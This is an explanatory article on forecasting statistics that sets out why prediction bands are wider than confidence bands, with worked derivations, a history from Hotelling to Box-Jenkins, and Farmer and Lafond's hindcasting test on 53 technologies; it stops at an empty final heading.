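# Prediction bands and confidence bands in forecasting: why they differ in width and how priors narrow them

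## What each band covers

Forecasters who fit a curve to past figures, such as oil prices or sales, and extend it into the future often shade a band around it to show how far off the forecast could be. Two kinds of band are common, and they look alike on a chart. A *confidence band* is a range for the trend, meaning the average outcome the model assigns to each date. A *prediction band* is a range for an individual future observation, such as next year's actual figure. The prediction band is wider, often several times wider, because individual observations scatter around the average.

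Suppose someone wants to estimate the average roll of a fair die. After 100 rolls that average 3.5, a 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 3.2 to 3.8. After 10,000 rolls with the same average, it runs from about 3.47 to 3.53, and it keeps narrowing toward 3.5 with more rolls. The prediction for the next roll is from 1 to 6 after 10,000 rolls, just as it was after ten. A 95% prediction has to include all six faces, since leaving out even one means a one-in-six chance of a miss. The confidence interval after 100 rolls contains none of the numbers on the die, which is fine because it is a range for the average, not for a single roll.

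### Trend, noise and doubt about the model

Most forecasting models treat an observation as the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, recommends calling these signal and noise, as engineers do. The signal is the *trend*, or expected outcome. *Noise* is the scatter of individual observations around the trend, and it includes measurement error as well as natural variation. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, written σ (sigma). If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% of observations lie within two standard deviations of the trend.

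The trend itself is also uncertain. A straight line has two parameters, its level and its slope, which the forecaster has to estimate from limited data. Another sample would have produced a slightly different line. A confidence band covers only this *parameter uncertainty*, while a prediction band also covers noise. More data reduces parameter uncertainty but not the noise. Chatfield warns that parameter uncertainty can still matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and for long-range forecasts.

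Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, reports both intervals for a regression of skin cancer mortality on latitude in 49 US states. At 40 degrees north, the fitted line gives 150 deaths per 10 million people. This is the best estimate of the average rate across all locations at that latitude and the best prediction for any one of them, such as Chambersburg, Pennsylvania. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 145 to 156. The 95% prediction interval for one location runs from about 111 to 189, which is seven times as wide. More data would barely narrow the prediction interval. Even if the average were known to be exactly 150, with a standard deviation of 20 between locations, the range for a single place would still be 110 to 190.

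*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form of the model. The trend may not be a straight line, or the errors may not behave as the model assumes. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on R-bloggers, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman identifies at least four sources of uncertainty: the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. The standard prediction band for a fitted line accounts for only the first two, so its stated width is conditional on the model being right.

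An *interval* is the band's range at one date. *Lead time* is how far the forecast reaches past the last data point, so a forecast for 2030 from data that end in 2025 has a lead time of five years. Bands around a trend line widen as lead time grows, because a small error in the slope adds up each year.

The percentage on a band usually applies to each date separately. Chatfield gives the example of a company that forecasts its monthly sales for the coming year, with a 95% interval for each month. The chance that sales fall outside the interval in at least one month is much greater than 5%, and would be 46% if the months were independent. Statisticians can also construct bands whose percentage applies to all dates together, and these are wider.

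### What "95%" means

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If 95% intervals do contain 95% of the outcomes, they are *calibrated*.

The 95% level is easiest to interpret for a prediction interval. If a forecaster repeatedly collected fresh data, fitted the model, stated an interval and then observed one new value, 95% of the new values would fall inside their intervals over many repetitions, provided the model's assumptions hold. Real forecasters can run something close to this test, because they can eventually check whether the future value fell inside the interval.

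A confidence interval is a range for something that nobody observes directly, such as a true average or a true slope. The standard definition goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1937. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability, in repeated sampling, of containing the true value. The 95% is a property of the procedure. Neyman considered whether a particular calculated interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative".

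Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to show why a 50% confidence interval need not have a 50% chance of containing the true average once it has been calculated. Their procedure takes two observations from a population and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of all samples produce an interval that contains the true average, so these are valid 50% confidence intervals, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether the true average is in it. Ordinary intervals around a trend line behave far better, and treating the confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value often does little harm in practice, but the definition of a confidence interval alone does not justify it.

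Another misreading, more important for forecasting, is that a 95% confidence interval will contain 95% of the estimates from future studies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) reject this in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If two studies of the same quantity are equally precise, the chance that the first study's interval contains the second study's estimate is 83%. Individual observations vary more than estimates, which average many observations, so the interval can contain a far smaller share of them. For the die, it contained none. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found that people often mistook confidence intervals for predictions of future outcomes.

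The *credible interval* is the Bayesian counterpart of the confidence interval. Given the data and the assumptions, the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval with 95% probability, which is how people tend to misread the confidence interval. The credible interval requires an extra assumption about how likely the different values were before the data were seen. When Neyman presented his theory of confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley objected that people needed the chance of the true value lying within the limits, and that nobody could work it out without first making such an assumption.

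A *prior* is the forecaster's judgment about the model's unknowns before using the data, expressed as a probability distribution. Updating the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which describes what the forecaster should then believe about the unknowns. A *strong* prior is one that outweighs the data, and it can make a band much narrower than the data alone would.

The credible intervals for the trend at every date form a *credible band*. A Bayesian prediction band comes from the *posterior predictive distribution*, which is the distribution of a future observation averaged over the posterior distribution of the model's parameters. For some simple models, with a prior spread evenly over all values, the credible interval and the confidence interval have the same limits and differ only in what the 95% means. The difference between the trend and a single observation exists in both Bayesian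 and frequentist statistics.

### One name for two bands

Chatfield prefers the term "prediction interval" for a range of future values because "confidence interval" usually refers to a quantity that is fixed but unknown, whereas a future value is still random when the forecast is made. Other writers have called this range "forecast limits", "prediction bounds", a "forecast region" or a "confidence interval".

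Software and official publications also misuse these terms. Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT function*, a help page for Excel, uses "confidence interval" for a range that should hold 95% of future points, which is a prediction interval. In *West Texas Intermediate crude oil price and NYMEX 95% confidence intervals* (2024), the US Energy Information Administration labels ranges for the future price of crude oil "95% confidence interval". The developers of sktime, a Python forecasting package, list the mix-up between interval forecasts and confidence intervals for the average under "frequent confusion in literature & python packages".

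The statistics package SAS can produce both kinds of band. According to SAS's *The REG Procedure*, the option CLM gives confidence limits for the mean, which account only for the estimation of the parameters. The option CLI gives a prediction interval, which the manual calls a "confidence interval for observed values" and which adds the variability of the error term. The manual's example fits a curve to the US population from 1790 to 2000. For 2030, the CLM range is 357 to 370 million and the CLI range is 355 to 372 million, only about 1.4 times as wide, because thirty years past the last data point the uncertainty about the curve is about as large as the noise. In the skin cancer example, by contrast, the line is estimated precisely, and nearly all of the prediction interval's width comes from noise. The ratio between the two bands depends on the data and the lead time, so no rule of thumb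 can convert one into the other.

If a chart does not make clear which band it shows, and the band extends back over the past data, the past points offer a rough way to tell. With plenty of data, a 95% prediction band should contain nearly all of them, while many will lie outside a confidence band.

### Eight yearly values

A small made-up data set illustrates the arithmetic of both bands. Suppose someone has measured a fast-growing quantity once a year for eight years and recorded its base-2 logarithm. A value of 3 on this scale means 2³ = 8 in the original units, and each increase of one is a doubling. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line.

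| Year | Value in doublings | Value in original units | Fitted trend | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.7 | 1 | +0.43 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 3.0 | 2 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 10.8 | 3 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 11.9 | 4 | −0.43 |
| 5 | 4.57 | 23.8 | 5 | −0.43 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 86.2 | 6 | +0.43 |
| 7 | 6.57 | 95.0 | 7 | −0.43 |
| 8 | 8.43 | 344.9 | 8 | +0.43 |

The fitted trend is the least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances from the points. Its slope is 1.0 a year, so the quantity doubles every year, and its value at the middle of the period (year 4.5) is 4.5. The residual standard deviation, which estimates σ, is 0.5. It is the square root of 1.48/6, where 1.48 is the sum of the eight squared distances and 6 is the number of points minus the line's two parameters.

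Bands on a logarithmic scale are easy to underrate because even half a doubling is a factor of about 1.4 in the original units. The trend in year 9 is 9 doublings, or 512 units. A band of plus or minus 2 doublings around it runs from 128 to 2,048 units, a factor of four each way. The band looks symmetrical on the logarithmic chart, but in the original units its upper limit is 1,536 above the central forecast and its lower limit is 384 below it.

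Someone asking how fast these eight values are growing needs the confidence band, which shows how far the true trend line could lie from the fitted one. The prediction band shows where next year's figure could fall. A manager deciding how much stock to make for next year needs the prediction band, since too much stock is costly to store and too little means lost sales. Suppose that year 9 turns out at 10.2. The 95% confidence interval for the trend in that year runs from about 8.05 to 9.95, and the 95% prediction interval for the figure itself runs from about 7.45 to 10.55. A forecaster who checked 10.2 against the confidence interval could conclude that growth had sped up, although the figure is within the prediction interval.

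## Bands around a fitted trend line, 1927 to 1963

The intervals for year 9, plus or minus 0.95 doublings for the trend and plus or minus 1.55 for the figure itself, come from two formulas that differ by a single term. Statisticians began to work on such errors in the late 1920s, when scientists were fitting growth curves to historical figures and extrapolating them. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed published an S-shaped "logistic" curve fitted to the US census counts from 1790 to 1910. According to *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, they had made the calculation in 1919, before the 1920 census results were available. A curve like theirs gives one figure for each future date, and a separate error estimate is needed to show how far off that figure might be.

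The statistician Harold Hotelling took up the problem in *Differential Equations Subject to Error and Population Estimates* (1927). *Applications of the Theory of Error to the Interpretation of Trends*, which he published with the economist Holbrook Working in 1929, deals with the error of the trend. Sampson's encyclopedia biography, *Hotelling, Harold*, credits the two with results on the standard error of the estimated line, meaning the typical distance between a fitted line and the true one. Arrow and Lehmann (2005), in *Harold Hotelling*, note that these confidence bands came several years before Neyman's theory of confidence intervals. They attribute Hotelling's lack of credit to his temperament. He liked to solve a hard problem and move on, while Neyman, who found the idea independently, built it into a general theory.

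In 1930 the economist Henry Schultz published *The Standard Error of a Forecast from a Curve*. The phrase "error of a forecast" could refer to the trend or to a single outcome. Penn State's lesson on regression uses "standard error of the fit" for the trend and "standard error of the prediction" for the outcome. Zellner and Hooper (1961) studied outcomes in *The Error of Forecast for Multivariate Regression Models*, deriving the distribution of the error when a model forecasts several variables at once.

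### Deriving the two formulas

Both formulas assume a straight-line trend and independent noise. Let n be the number of observations, m the average of their dates, and Sxx the sum of the squared distances of the dates from m. For the eight yearly values, n is 8, m is 4.5 and Sxx is 42. The observation at date tᵢ is

yᵢ = α + β(tᵢ − m) + eᵢ

Here α is the level of the trend in the middle of the period, β is its slope, and eᵢ is that year's noise, which has standard deviation σ and does not depend on the noise in other years.

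The least-squares estimate of the level is the average of the observations. An average of n independent values has variance σ²/n (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights (tᵢ − m)/Sxx. Multiplying a value by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so the slope's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which equals σ²/Sxx.

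The slope weights sum to zero, which makes the errors in the level and the slope uncorrelated, so their variances can simply be added. At date t the slope's error counts (t − m) times over. The variance of the fitted trend is therefore σ²L, where

L = 1/n + (t − m)²/Sxx

The variance of the fitted trend line is the sum of two terms. The first comes from uncertainty about the level and is the same at every date. The second comes from uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

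The error in predicting a single new observation is the sum of the fitted trend's error, with variance σ²L, and the observation's own noise, with variance σ². The new noise arises after the forecaster has collected the data and fitted the line, so it is independent of the estimates. The derivation in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) also uses this independence. The variances therefore add, giving σ²(1 + L).

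Each interval extends a certain number of standard errors either side of the forecast. For 95% the multiplier would be 1.96 if σ were known exactly. With σ estimated from eight points, the right multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom (the eight points minus the line's two parameters), and it is 2.447. The half-widths are therefore

- for the trend: 2.447 × σ × √L
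- for a single observation: 2.447 × σ × √(1 + L)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the multiplier and σ, and leaves a ratio of √(1 + 1/L).

At the average x-value, L is 1/n, so the prediction band is √(n + 1) times as wide as the confidence band. The ratio is 3 for eight points and 7.1 for the 49 states in the skin cancer example, which explains the sevenfold difference at 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude of 39.5. The ratio is only 2.8 at 28 degrees north, far from the average, where Penn State reports a confidence interval of 207 to 237 deaths and a prediction interval of 181 to 263.

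The same thing happens to the eight yearly values as the forecast moves away from them. With σ at 0.5, the half-widths in doublings are:

| Date | L | Trend | Single observation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the period (4.5) | 0.125 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 3.0 |
| Year 9 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.6 |
| Year 13 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 2.06 | 1.2 |
| Year 30 | 15.6 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 1.03 |

In the original units, the trend line reaches 8,192 in year 13. The confidence interval runs from about 2,600 to 25,900, and the prediction interval from about 2,000 to 34,000.

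A simulation in McGill University's *Prediction and Prediction Variability* checks the second formula on data that meet all its assumptions. It generates 100 points from a known line with a noise standard deviation of 20, fits a line to them, and then draws 20 new points. At the left-hand edge of the data, the half-width is about 8 for the trend and 41 for a new observation. Nineteen of the 20 new points fell inside the prediction band, matching the 95% it should contain on average. The simulation does not test extrapolation, because the new points came from the same range as the old ones.

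### More data and longer lead times

If the forecaster had ten independent readings for each of the eight years instead of one, L would fall to a tenth of its former value at every date, and the multiplier would fall from 2.447 to 1.99 because 80 readings give a better estimate of σ. In year 13 the half-width would drop from 1.66 to 0.43 for the trend and from 2.06 to 1.08 for a single reading. With a hundred readings a year, the half-widths would be 0.13 and 0.99. As readings are added, the confidence band keeps shrinking toward zero, but the prediction band levels off at about two σ either side of the trend, which here is one doubling. That limit drops only if better measurement reduces the noise itself.

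The readings have to be independent for this to work. Averaging ten clerks' counts of the same year's sales reduces the counting error, but all ten counts still include whatever made that year unusually good or bad. They therefore give much less information about the trend than ten independent readings would.

The timing of the extra data also matters. With two readings a year for eight years, the half-width for the trend in year 13, five years past the end of the data, is 1.03. With one reading a year for sixteen years, the half-width five years past the end is 0.77. Both records have 16 readings, but the longer one gives a much more precise estimate of the slope because its Sxx is 340 instead of 84.

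At long lead times the prediction and confidence bands approach each other because uncertainty about the slope dominates both. In year 9, noise accounts for 62% of the forecast variance for a single observation and slope uncertainty for 30%. By year 13, slope uncertainty accounts for 60% and noise for 35%. Slope uncertainty overtakes noise at a distance of √Sxx from the middle of the data, about three years after the last of the eight observations. With sixteen yearly observations, this would happen about eleven years after the last one.

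Confusing the two bands therefore does relatively little harm in a forecast far beyond a short record. It does the most harm in a forecast of next year's figure, or when the record is long and the trend well estimated. This assumes that errors are independent and that the noise is as large in year 30 as in year 9. If errors accumulate over time, the noise also grows with the lead time, and the formulas above no longer apply.

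### One date or the whole line

All the half-widths so far are *pointwise*, meaning that each applies to one date at a time. *Simultaneous* bands cover the true trend at all dates together. *Simultaneous confidence bands for contrasts between several nonlinear regression curves* (2015) traces the problem of constructing such bands for regression to Working and Hotelling, who derived their multiplier from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

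The argument is short. The fitted line can go wrong in only two ways, through its level and through its slope. Divide each of these errors by its own standard error, then square the two results and add them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the error of the line at any date, measured in standard errors for that date, is never larger than the square root of this sum. One number therefore limits the error at all dates, past and future. If σ is known, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and stays below 5.99 in 95% of samples. The multiplier is √5.99, or 2.45, instead of the 1.96 that applies to a single date. (It is a coincidence that this is also the pointwise multiplier for eight points with σ estimated.)

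Statistics LibreTexts' *The Working-Hotelling Bands* describes the bands geometrically. Each possible line is a point on a chart with level on one axis and slope on the other, and the 95% confidence region on that chart is an ellipse. Drawing all the lines represented in the ellipse on the original chart fills the area between the two branches of a hyperbola. Working and Hotelling covered only the case of known variances, because the F-distribution needed when σ is estimated was not available until George Snedecor's work in 1934. The modern multiplier is √(2F), where F is the 95% point of that distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom.

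For the eight yearly values, F is 5.14 and the multiplier is 3.21, so the simultaneous confidence band is about 1.3 times as wide as the pointwise one. Its half-widths are 0.57 in the middle of the period, 1.25 in year 9 and 2.18 in year 13. From year 12 on, it is wider than the pointwise band for individual observations, which has a half-width of 2.06 in year 13, even though the trend is less uncertain than a single observation. Widths should therefore be compared only between two pointwise bands or two simultaneous ones.

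Covering several future observations is harder because each brings new noise, so the multiplier depends on how many the forecaster wants to cover. The Bonferroni correction, a common method, splits the permitted 5% chance of a miss equally among the observations. Covering years 9 to 13 together therefore requires a 99% interval for each year, which raises the multiplier to 3.71. The half-width increases from 1.55 to 2.35 in year 9 and from 2.06 to 3.13 in year 13. According to lecture notes from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the intervals can become too wide to be useful if there are enough simultaneous predictions.

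### Curved trends

When a trend bends, a forecaster can fit a curve by adding a squared term to the line (a quadratic) or both squared and cubed terms (a cubic). Guest (1950), in *Estimation of the Error at a Point on a Least-Squares Curve*, published curves and tables for finding the error of such polynomials when the observations are equally spaced. Dudley Cowden's *The Perils of Polynomials* (1963) begins with the warning that "it is extremely dangerous to extrapolate a polynomial trend". Cowden studied only one of these dangers, statistical error, and found that it is already very large at the ends of the data and "increases alarmingly" beyond them.

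His most general result is that for a polynomial of degree d, the relative variance L is itself a polynomial of degree 2d in the distance from the middle of the data. The highest power of the distance in L is therefore the second for a straight line, as in the formula above, the fourth for a quadratic and the sixth for a cubic. The standard error is proportional to the square root of L, so far from the data it grows with the distance for a line, its square for a quadratic and its cube for a cubic.

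The eight yearly values show how quickly this gets out of hand. With σ at 0.5 in each case, the standard error of the fitted trend is:

| Fitted curve | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.70 | 2.67 |
| Cubic | 0.47 | 1.23 | 11.3 |

The three curves are about equally well determined at the last observation. Five years later, the standard error of the cubic is more than 11 doublings, a factor of about 2,500, so its extrapolation is almost uninformative.

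The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A quadratic fitted to the eight values bends slightly upward and reaches 15.7 doublings in year 13, compared with 13 for the straight line. That is above the upper limit of the straight line's 95% prediction interval, about 15.1. Yet the two curves fit the eight points almost equally well, with a residual standard deviation of 0.49 for the quadratic and 0.50 for the line. The quadratic's 95% confidence interval in year 13 runs from about 9.0 to 22.5 doublings, or from roughly 500 units to nearly 6 million.

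Fitting a straight line gives a band that leaves out all uncertainty about curvature, while fitting a quadratic gives one too wide to be of much use. A prior that makes strong curvature unlikely gives a band between the two.

### Whether one history is a sample

According to Penn State's lesson, both formulas require errors that are independent, normally distributed and equally variable at all dates. Normality matters much more for the prediction interval, because the formula for the trend works with averages, in which unusual errors tend to cancel out, while a single future observation keeps its full error. The date must also be within the range of the data, a condition that no forecast meets.

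Economists of the 1920s doubted that economic data could meet the conditions for valid probable errors. Biddle (2017), in *Statistical Inference in Economics, 1920–1965*, describes their case as sophisticated and reasonable. Its most prominent advocate was Warren Persons, who devoted much of his 1923 presidential address to the American Statistical Association to forecasting. Persons argued that a time series is not a random sample from any real population and that its successive values depend on one another. He added that forecasters usually know of ways the coming period will differ from the past, and that a probable error calculated from old data cannot account for this knowledge. He preferred to check whether a relationship was stable across parts of the record and agreed with other evidence.

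Schultz shared some of these doubts, although he had written on the standard error of a forecast. In a 1938 book he wrote that standard errors from time series do not give the probability that a true value lies between certain limits, because "the universe" of a time series "does not 'stay put'". He treated such standard errors as just one measure of how well a curve fits. The agricultural economist Elmer Working had made a related complaint in 1930. He thought refined methods made people more confident in their measurements while making it harder to see what the measurements meant, and that sampling theory gave no valid ground for expecting past relationships to continue.

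Others replied that an imperfect measure of error is better than none. Koopmans (1936), in *Linear Regression Analysis of Economic Time Series*, accepted that "repeated samples" are much more hypothetical in economics than in agricultural experiments, because nobody can rerun history. He defined a repeated sample as the values the variables would have taken in the same years if the systematic part had been the same and the accidental errors had been drawn afresh. Under this definition, only the errors need a probability distribution, and the trend can be treated as fixed. Koopmans conceded that the resulting measures of reliability would be less precise than in other fields. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo took the idea further by proposing to treat a time series as the output of a mechanism that could have produced infinitely many others.

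Biddle finds that this answered the objection about the missing population but not the objection that the mechanism may change. Probability-based methods took at least twenty years to become standard in economics. In his 1953 textbook, Lawrence Klein discussed the reliability of forecasts almost entirely in terms of sampling error and the variance of the residuals, the two terms in σ²(1 + L). He allowed that "structural change" could make a forecast inaccurate, but the formula has no term for it.

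Dependence between successive observations was an easier problem. *Confidence Bands for Polynomial Curves* (Hoel, 1954) gave a method for bands around growth curves that does not assume independence over time, but it gives only a lower bound for the confidence level. Haavelmo's followers at the Cowles Commission, an economic research group, instead estimated a simple model of how one period's error depends on earlier ones and used the estimates to remove the dependence. Biddle doubts that this would have satisfied the earlier generation, since Schultz had observed that the rises and falls in a time series generally do not repeat one another exactly.

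## Series that drift, from 1970

In many series, some of one year's noise carries over into later years. A company that wins new customers in a good year usually keeps some of them, so its later growth starts from a higher level. The straight-line formulas assume that each year's noise vanishes the next year, so a forecaster using them expects sales to fall back toward the line after an unusually good year.

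George Box and Gwilym Jenkins gave forecasters a practical way to handle such series in their 1970 textbook *Time Series Analysis*. They modelled the change from one period to the next instead of the level. The simplest growing series of this kind is a *random walk with drift*, which moves each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each move starts from the level reached the year before, so the shock stays in the level permanently. After Nelson and Plosser (1982) argued in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* that US economic data behave this way, many economists came to believe that US real output does not return to a fixed trend after a shock.

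The two views give different forecasts once a new value is observed. Suppose again that the year 9 value in the eight-value example is 10.2, 1.2 doublings above the straight line. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend refits the line, which moves only a little, and expects 10.5 for year 10. A forecaster who assumes drift starts from 10.2, adds the average yearly change, and expects 11.3.

### Deriving the forecast error

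Let T be the number of past yearly changes and h the lead time in years. Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, no longer the scatter around a line. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the past changes. The values in between cancel, so the estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by T. The forecast is the latest value plus h times the estimated drift.

The forecast can miss for two reasons:

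- **Future shocks.** Between now and the forecast date, h new shocks will accumulate. They are independent, so their variances add up to hσ².
- **Doubt about the drift.** The estimate is an average of T changes, so its variance is σ²/T. The forecast multiplies the error by h, which multiplies the variance by h² and gives h²σ²/T.

Future shocks have no influence on the past changes, so the two variances add:

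variance of the forecast error = σ²(h + h²/T)

M. Sampson published this formula in 1991. Standard textbook formulas often omit the h²/T term because, as Chatfield explains, they treat the model's parameters as known exactly.

The trend in this model is the expected path from the latest observation onward. Its confidence band has zero width at the latest observation, whose value is known, and widens in proportion to the lead time h as the error in the estimated drift adds up. The standard error of the trend is σh/√T, where T is the number of past changes, and the standard error for a single future observation is √(1 + T/h) times as large. With 40 past changes, the prediction band is 6.4 times as wide as the confidence band one year ahead, 2.2 times as wide ten years ahead and 1.4 times as wide forty years ahead.

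Doubling the length of the record cuts the variance of a straight line's estimated slope to about an eighth, but it only halves the variance of the estimated drift. Measuring more often over the same period does not improve the drift estimate, which depends only on the first and last values. Even if the drift were known exactly, the prediction band would widen with √h, where h is the lead time, whereas the band around a fixed trend with known parameters has the same width at every lead time.

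### The eight values again

The seven yearly changes in the example are 0.14, 1.86, 0.14, 1.00, 1.86, 0.14 and 1.86. They average 1.0, the same as the slope of the fitted line, and their standard deviation is 0.86. The 95% multiplier is 2.447, as before, because seven changes minus one estimated average leave six degrees of freedom. These are the half-widths in doublings:

| Date | Fixed trend: trend | Fixed trend: single observation | Random walk: drift alone | Random walk: single observation |
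|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| Year 13 | 1.66 | 2.06 | 3.98 | 6.16 |
| Year 30 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

In year 13, five years past the end of the data, the random walk's prediction band is three times as wide as the straight line's, measured in doublings. The central forecasts are close, at 13.4 doublings for the random walk and 13 for the straight line. In the original units, the straight line's interval runs from about 2,000 to 34,000, and the random walk's from about 150 to 790,000. Both forecasts use the same eight numbers and the same growth rate, and differ only in whether they assume that shocks last.

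Ignoring uncertainty about the drift would reduce the random walk's half-width in year 13 from 6.2 to 4.7, which is still more than twice the straight line's.

### Choosing between a fixed trend and drift

The eight values zigzag around the line, which favours the fixed trend. If noise lasts only one year, a large rise tends to be followed by a small one, and the correlation between successive changes should be about −0.5. In a random walk, successive changes are unrelated, so the correlation should be about zero. In the example it is −0.67, but with only seven changes its standard error is roughly 0.38. That puts it less than two standard errors from zero, so eight values are too few to decide between a fixed trend and a random walk.

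The effect of choosing the wrong model depends on whether the forecaster mistakes a random walk for a fixed trend or a fixed trend for a random walk. The next table compares the standard error a forecaster would state for year 13 with the actual one, assuming noise of 0.5 around a fixed trend and yearly shocks of 0.86 in a random walk.

| True behaviour | Model used | Stated standard error | Actual standard error |
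|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | Fixed trend | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fixed trend | Random walk | 2.52 | 1.05 |
| Random walk | Fixed trend | 0.84 | 2.70 |
| Random walk | Random walk | 2.52 | 2.52 |

A forecaster who assumes a random walk when the trend is fixed makes only slightly worse forecasts but states a band more than twice as wide as necessary. Fitting a line to a random walk also makes the forecasts only slightly worse, but the stated band is less than a third as wide as it should be.

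Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, found the same asymmetry in simulated series of 100 observations. When they fitted a random walk to series with a fixed trend, the reported standard error of the growth rate was about ten times too large. When they fitted a fixed trend to random walks, it was about twelve times too small. Each factor is roughly the square root of the number of observations, so a wrong assumption about shocks distorts the standard error more in a longer record, although the assumption is also easier to test.

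Statisticians use *unit-root tests* to check whether shocks to a series persist. These tests often cannot tell a random walk from a fixed trend whose shocks fade slowly. *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series* argues that the useful question about US output is how much of its movement comes from lasting shocks and how much from fading ones, and that existing data cannot answer it accurately. Testing can still improve forecasts. In *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (2000) compared always modelling the changes in a series, never doing so, and testing first. Testing first routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always modelling the changes, and under some conditions it also beat never doing so. Choosing a model from the data also adds uncertainty. In a simulation in *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope*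 (2016), software chose the form of the model from the data, and its intervals contained a smaller share of outcomes than their stated level, especially at longer lead times.

### A test on 53 technologies

A band's width depends heavily on the assumption about shocks, so forecasters need to check it against real outcomes, but one short series offers few chances to do so. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pooled many short series of technology costs. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals, beer and milk, mostly from a database built at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the records were only 15 or 20 years long.

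They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift and tested the model by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting past years using only earlier data. For each technology they took six consecutive years of costs and estimated the drift and the standard deviation from the five yearly changes. They forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward by a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

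Errors for transistors, whose costs fell by about 40% a year, and for milk, whose costs fell by about 2%, are not directly comparable. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the standard deviation estimated from its own five changes. If the model is right, the average squared value of the result depends only on the lead time and the number of changes:

average squared error = (T − 1)/(T − 3) × (h + h²/T)

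The extra factor is needed because a standard deviation estimated from a few changes is sometimes far too small, which makes the error very large relative to it. With five changes the factor is 2, so the predicted average is 2.4 one year ahead and 200 twenty years ahead. A typical error should therefore grow from about 1.5 standard deviations of the yearly changes to about 14.

The errors grew with lead time at close to the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so bands from the plain formula would have been about 30% too narrow.

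Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to *autocorrelation*, a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. In their corrected model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, so a shock of size v eventually moves the level by (1 + θ)v. Each shock therefore adds (1 + θ)² times its variance to the variance of a long-range forecast, while the variance of the yearly changes is only 1 + θ² times the shock variance. At long lead times, the plain formula understates the variance by a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 for θ = 0.63.

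If θ were −1, each shock would cancel itself a year later, as it does with a fixed trend. The fixed trend and the plain random walk are therefore special cases of one model, with θ equal to −1 and 0 respectively. The errors implied a positive θ, so the bands are even wider than the plain random walk's.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it best reproduced the size of the errors, so the match in overall size does not test the model. The match in shape is better evidence, since one value had to fit 20 lead times at once. They also simulated thousands of copies of their data set with θ at 0.63, and the distributions of the real and simulated errors looked similar. The distributions did not look similar with θ at zero or at 0.25, which was roughly the average of the values estimated from the individual series.

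Part of the autocorrelation may come from the way the costs were recorded. Many figures are yearly averages, and Holbrook Working, Hotelling's co-author on trend bands, had shown in 1960 that yearly averages of a random walk have correlated changes. For a cost that varies continuously, averaging produces a θ of about 0.27, close to the average of the individual estimates. Averaging does not explain why a θ of 0.63 was needed to match the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond thought the true θ probably differs between technologies, so a single value for all of them would be a simplification.

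Another weakness is the selection of technologies. Farmer and Lafond used each full record to decide whether a technology was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and gasoline. The test therefore covers only technologies that turned out to improve. Costs also tended to fall a little less than forecast at long lead times, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

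Technologies that improved faster also had more variable yearly changes, so a steep trend usually comes with a wide band. On average, a technology whose costs fell by 10% a year had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and one whose costs fell three times as fast had a much larger one. Longer windows reduced the errors by about as much as the formula predicts for constant drift and variability, which is a reason to use the whole record. This roughly held for windows of up to 35 changes, although only five technologies had records long enough for that.

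Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes ending in 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt. Their central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95% prediction interval from about 2 cents to more than a dollar. They put the chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 at about 5%.

### Later tests and rival models

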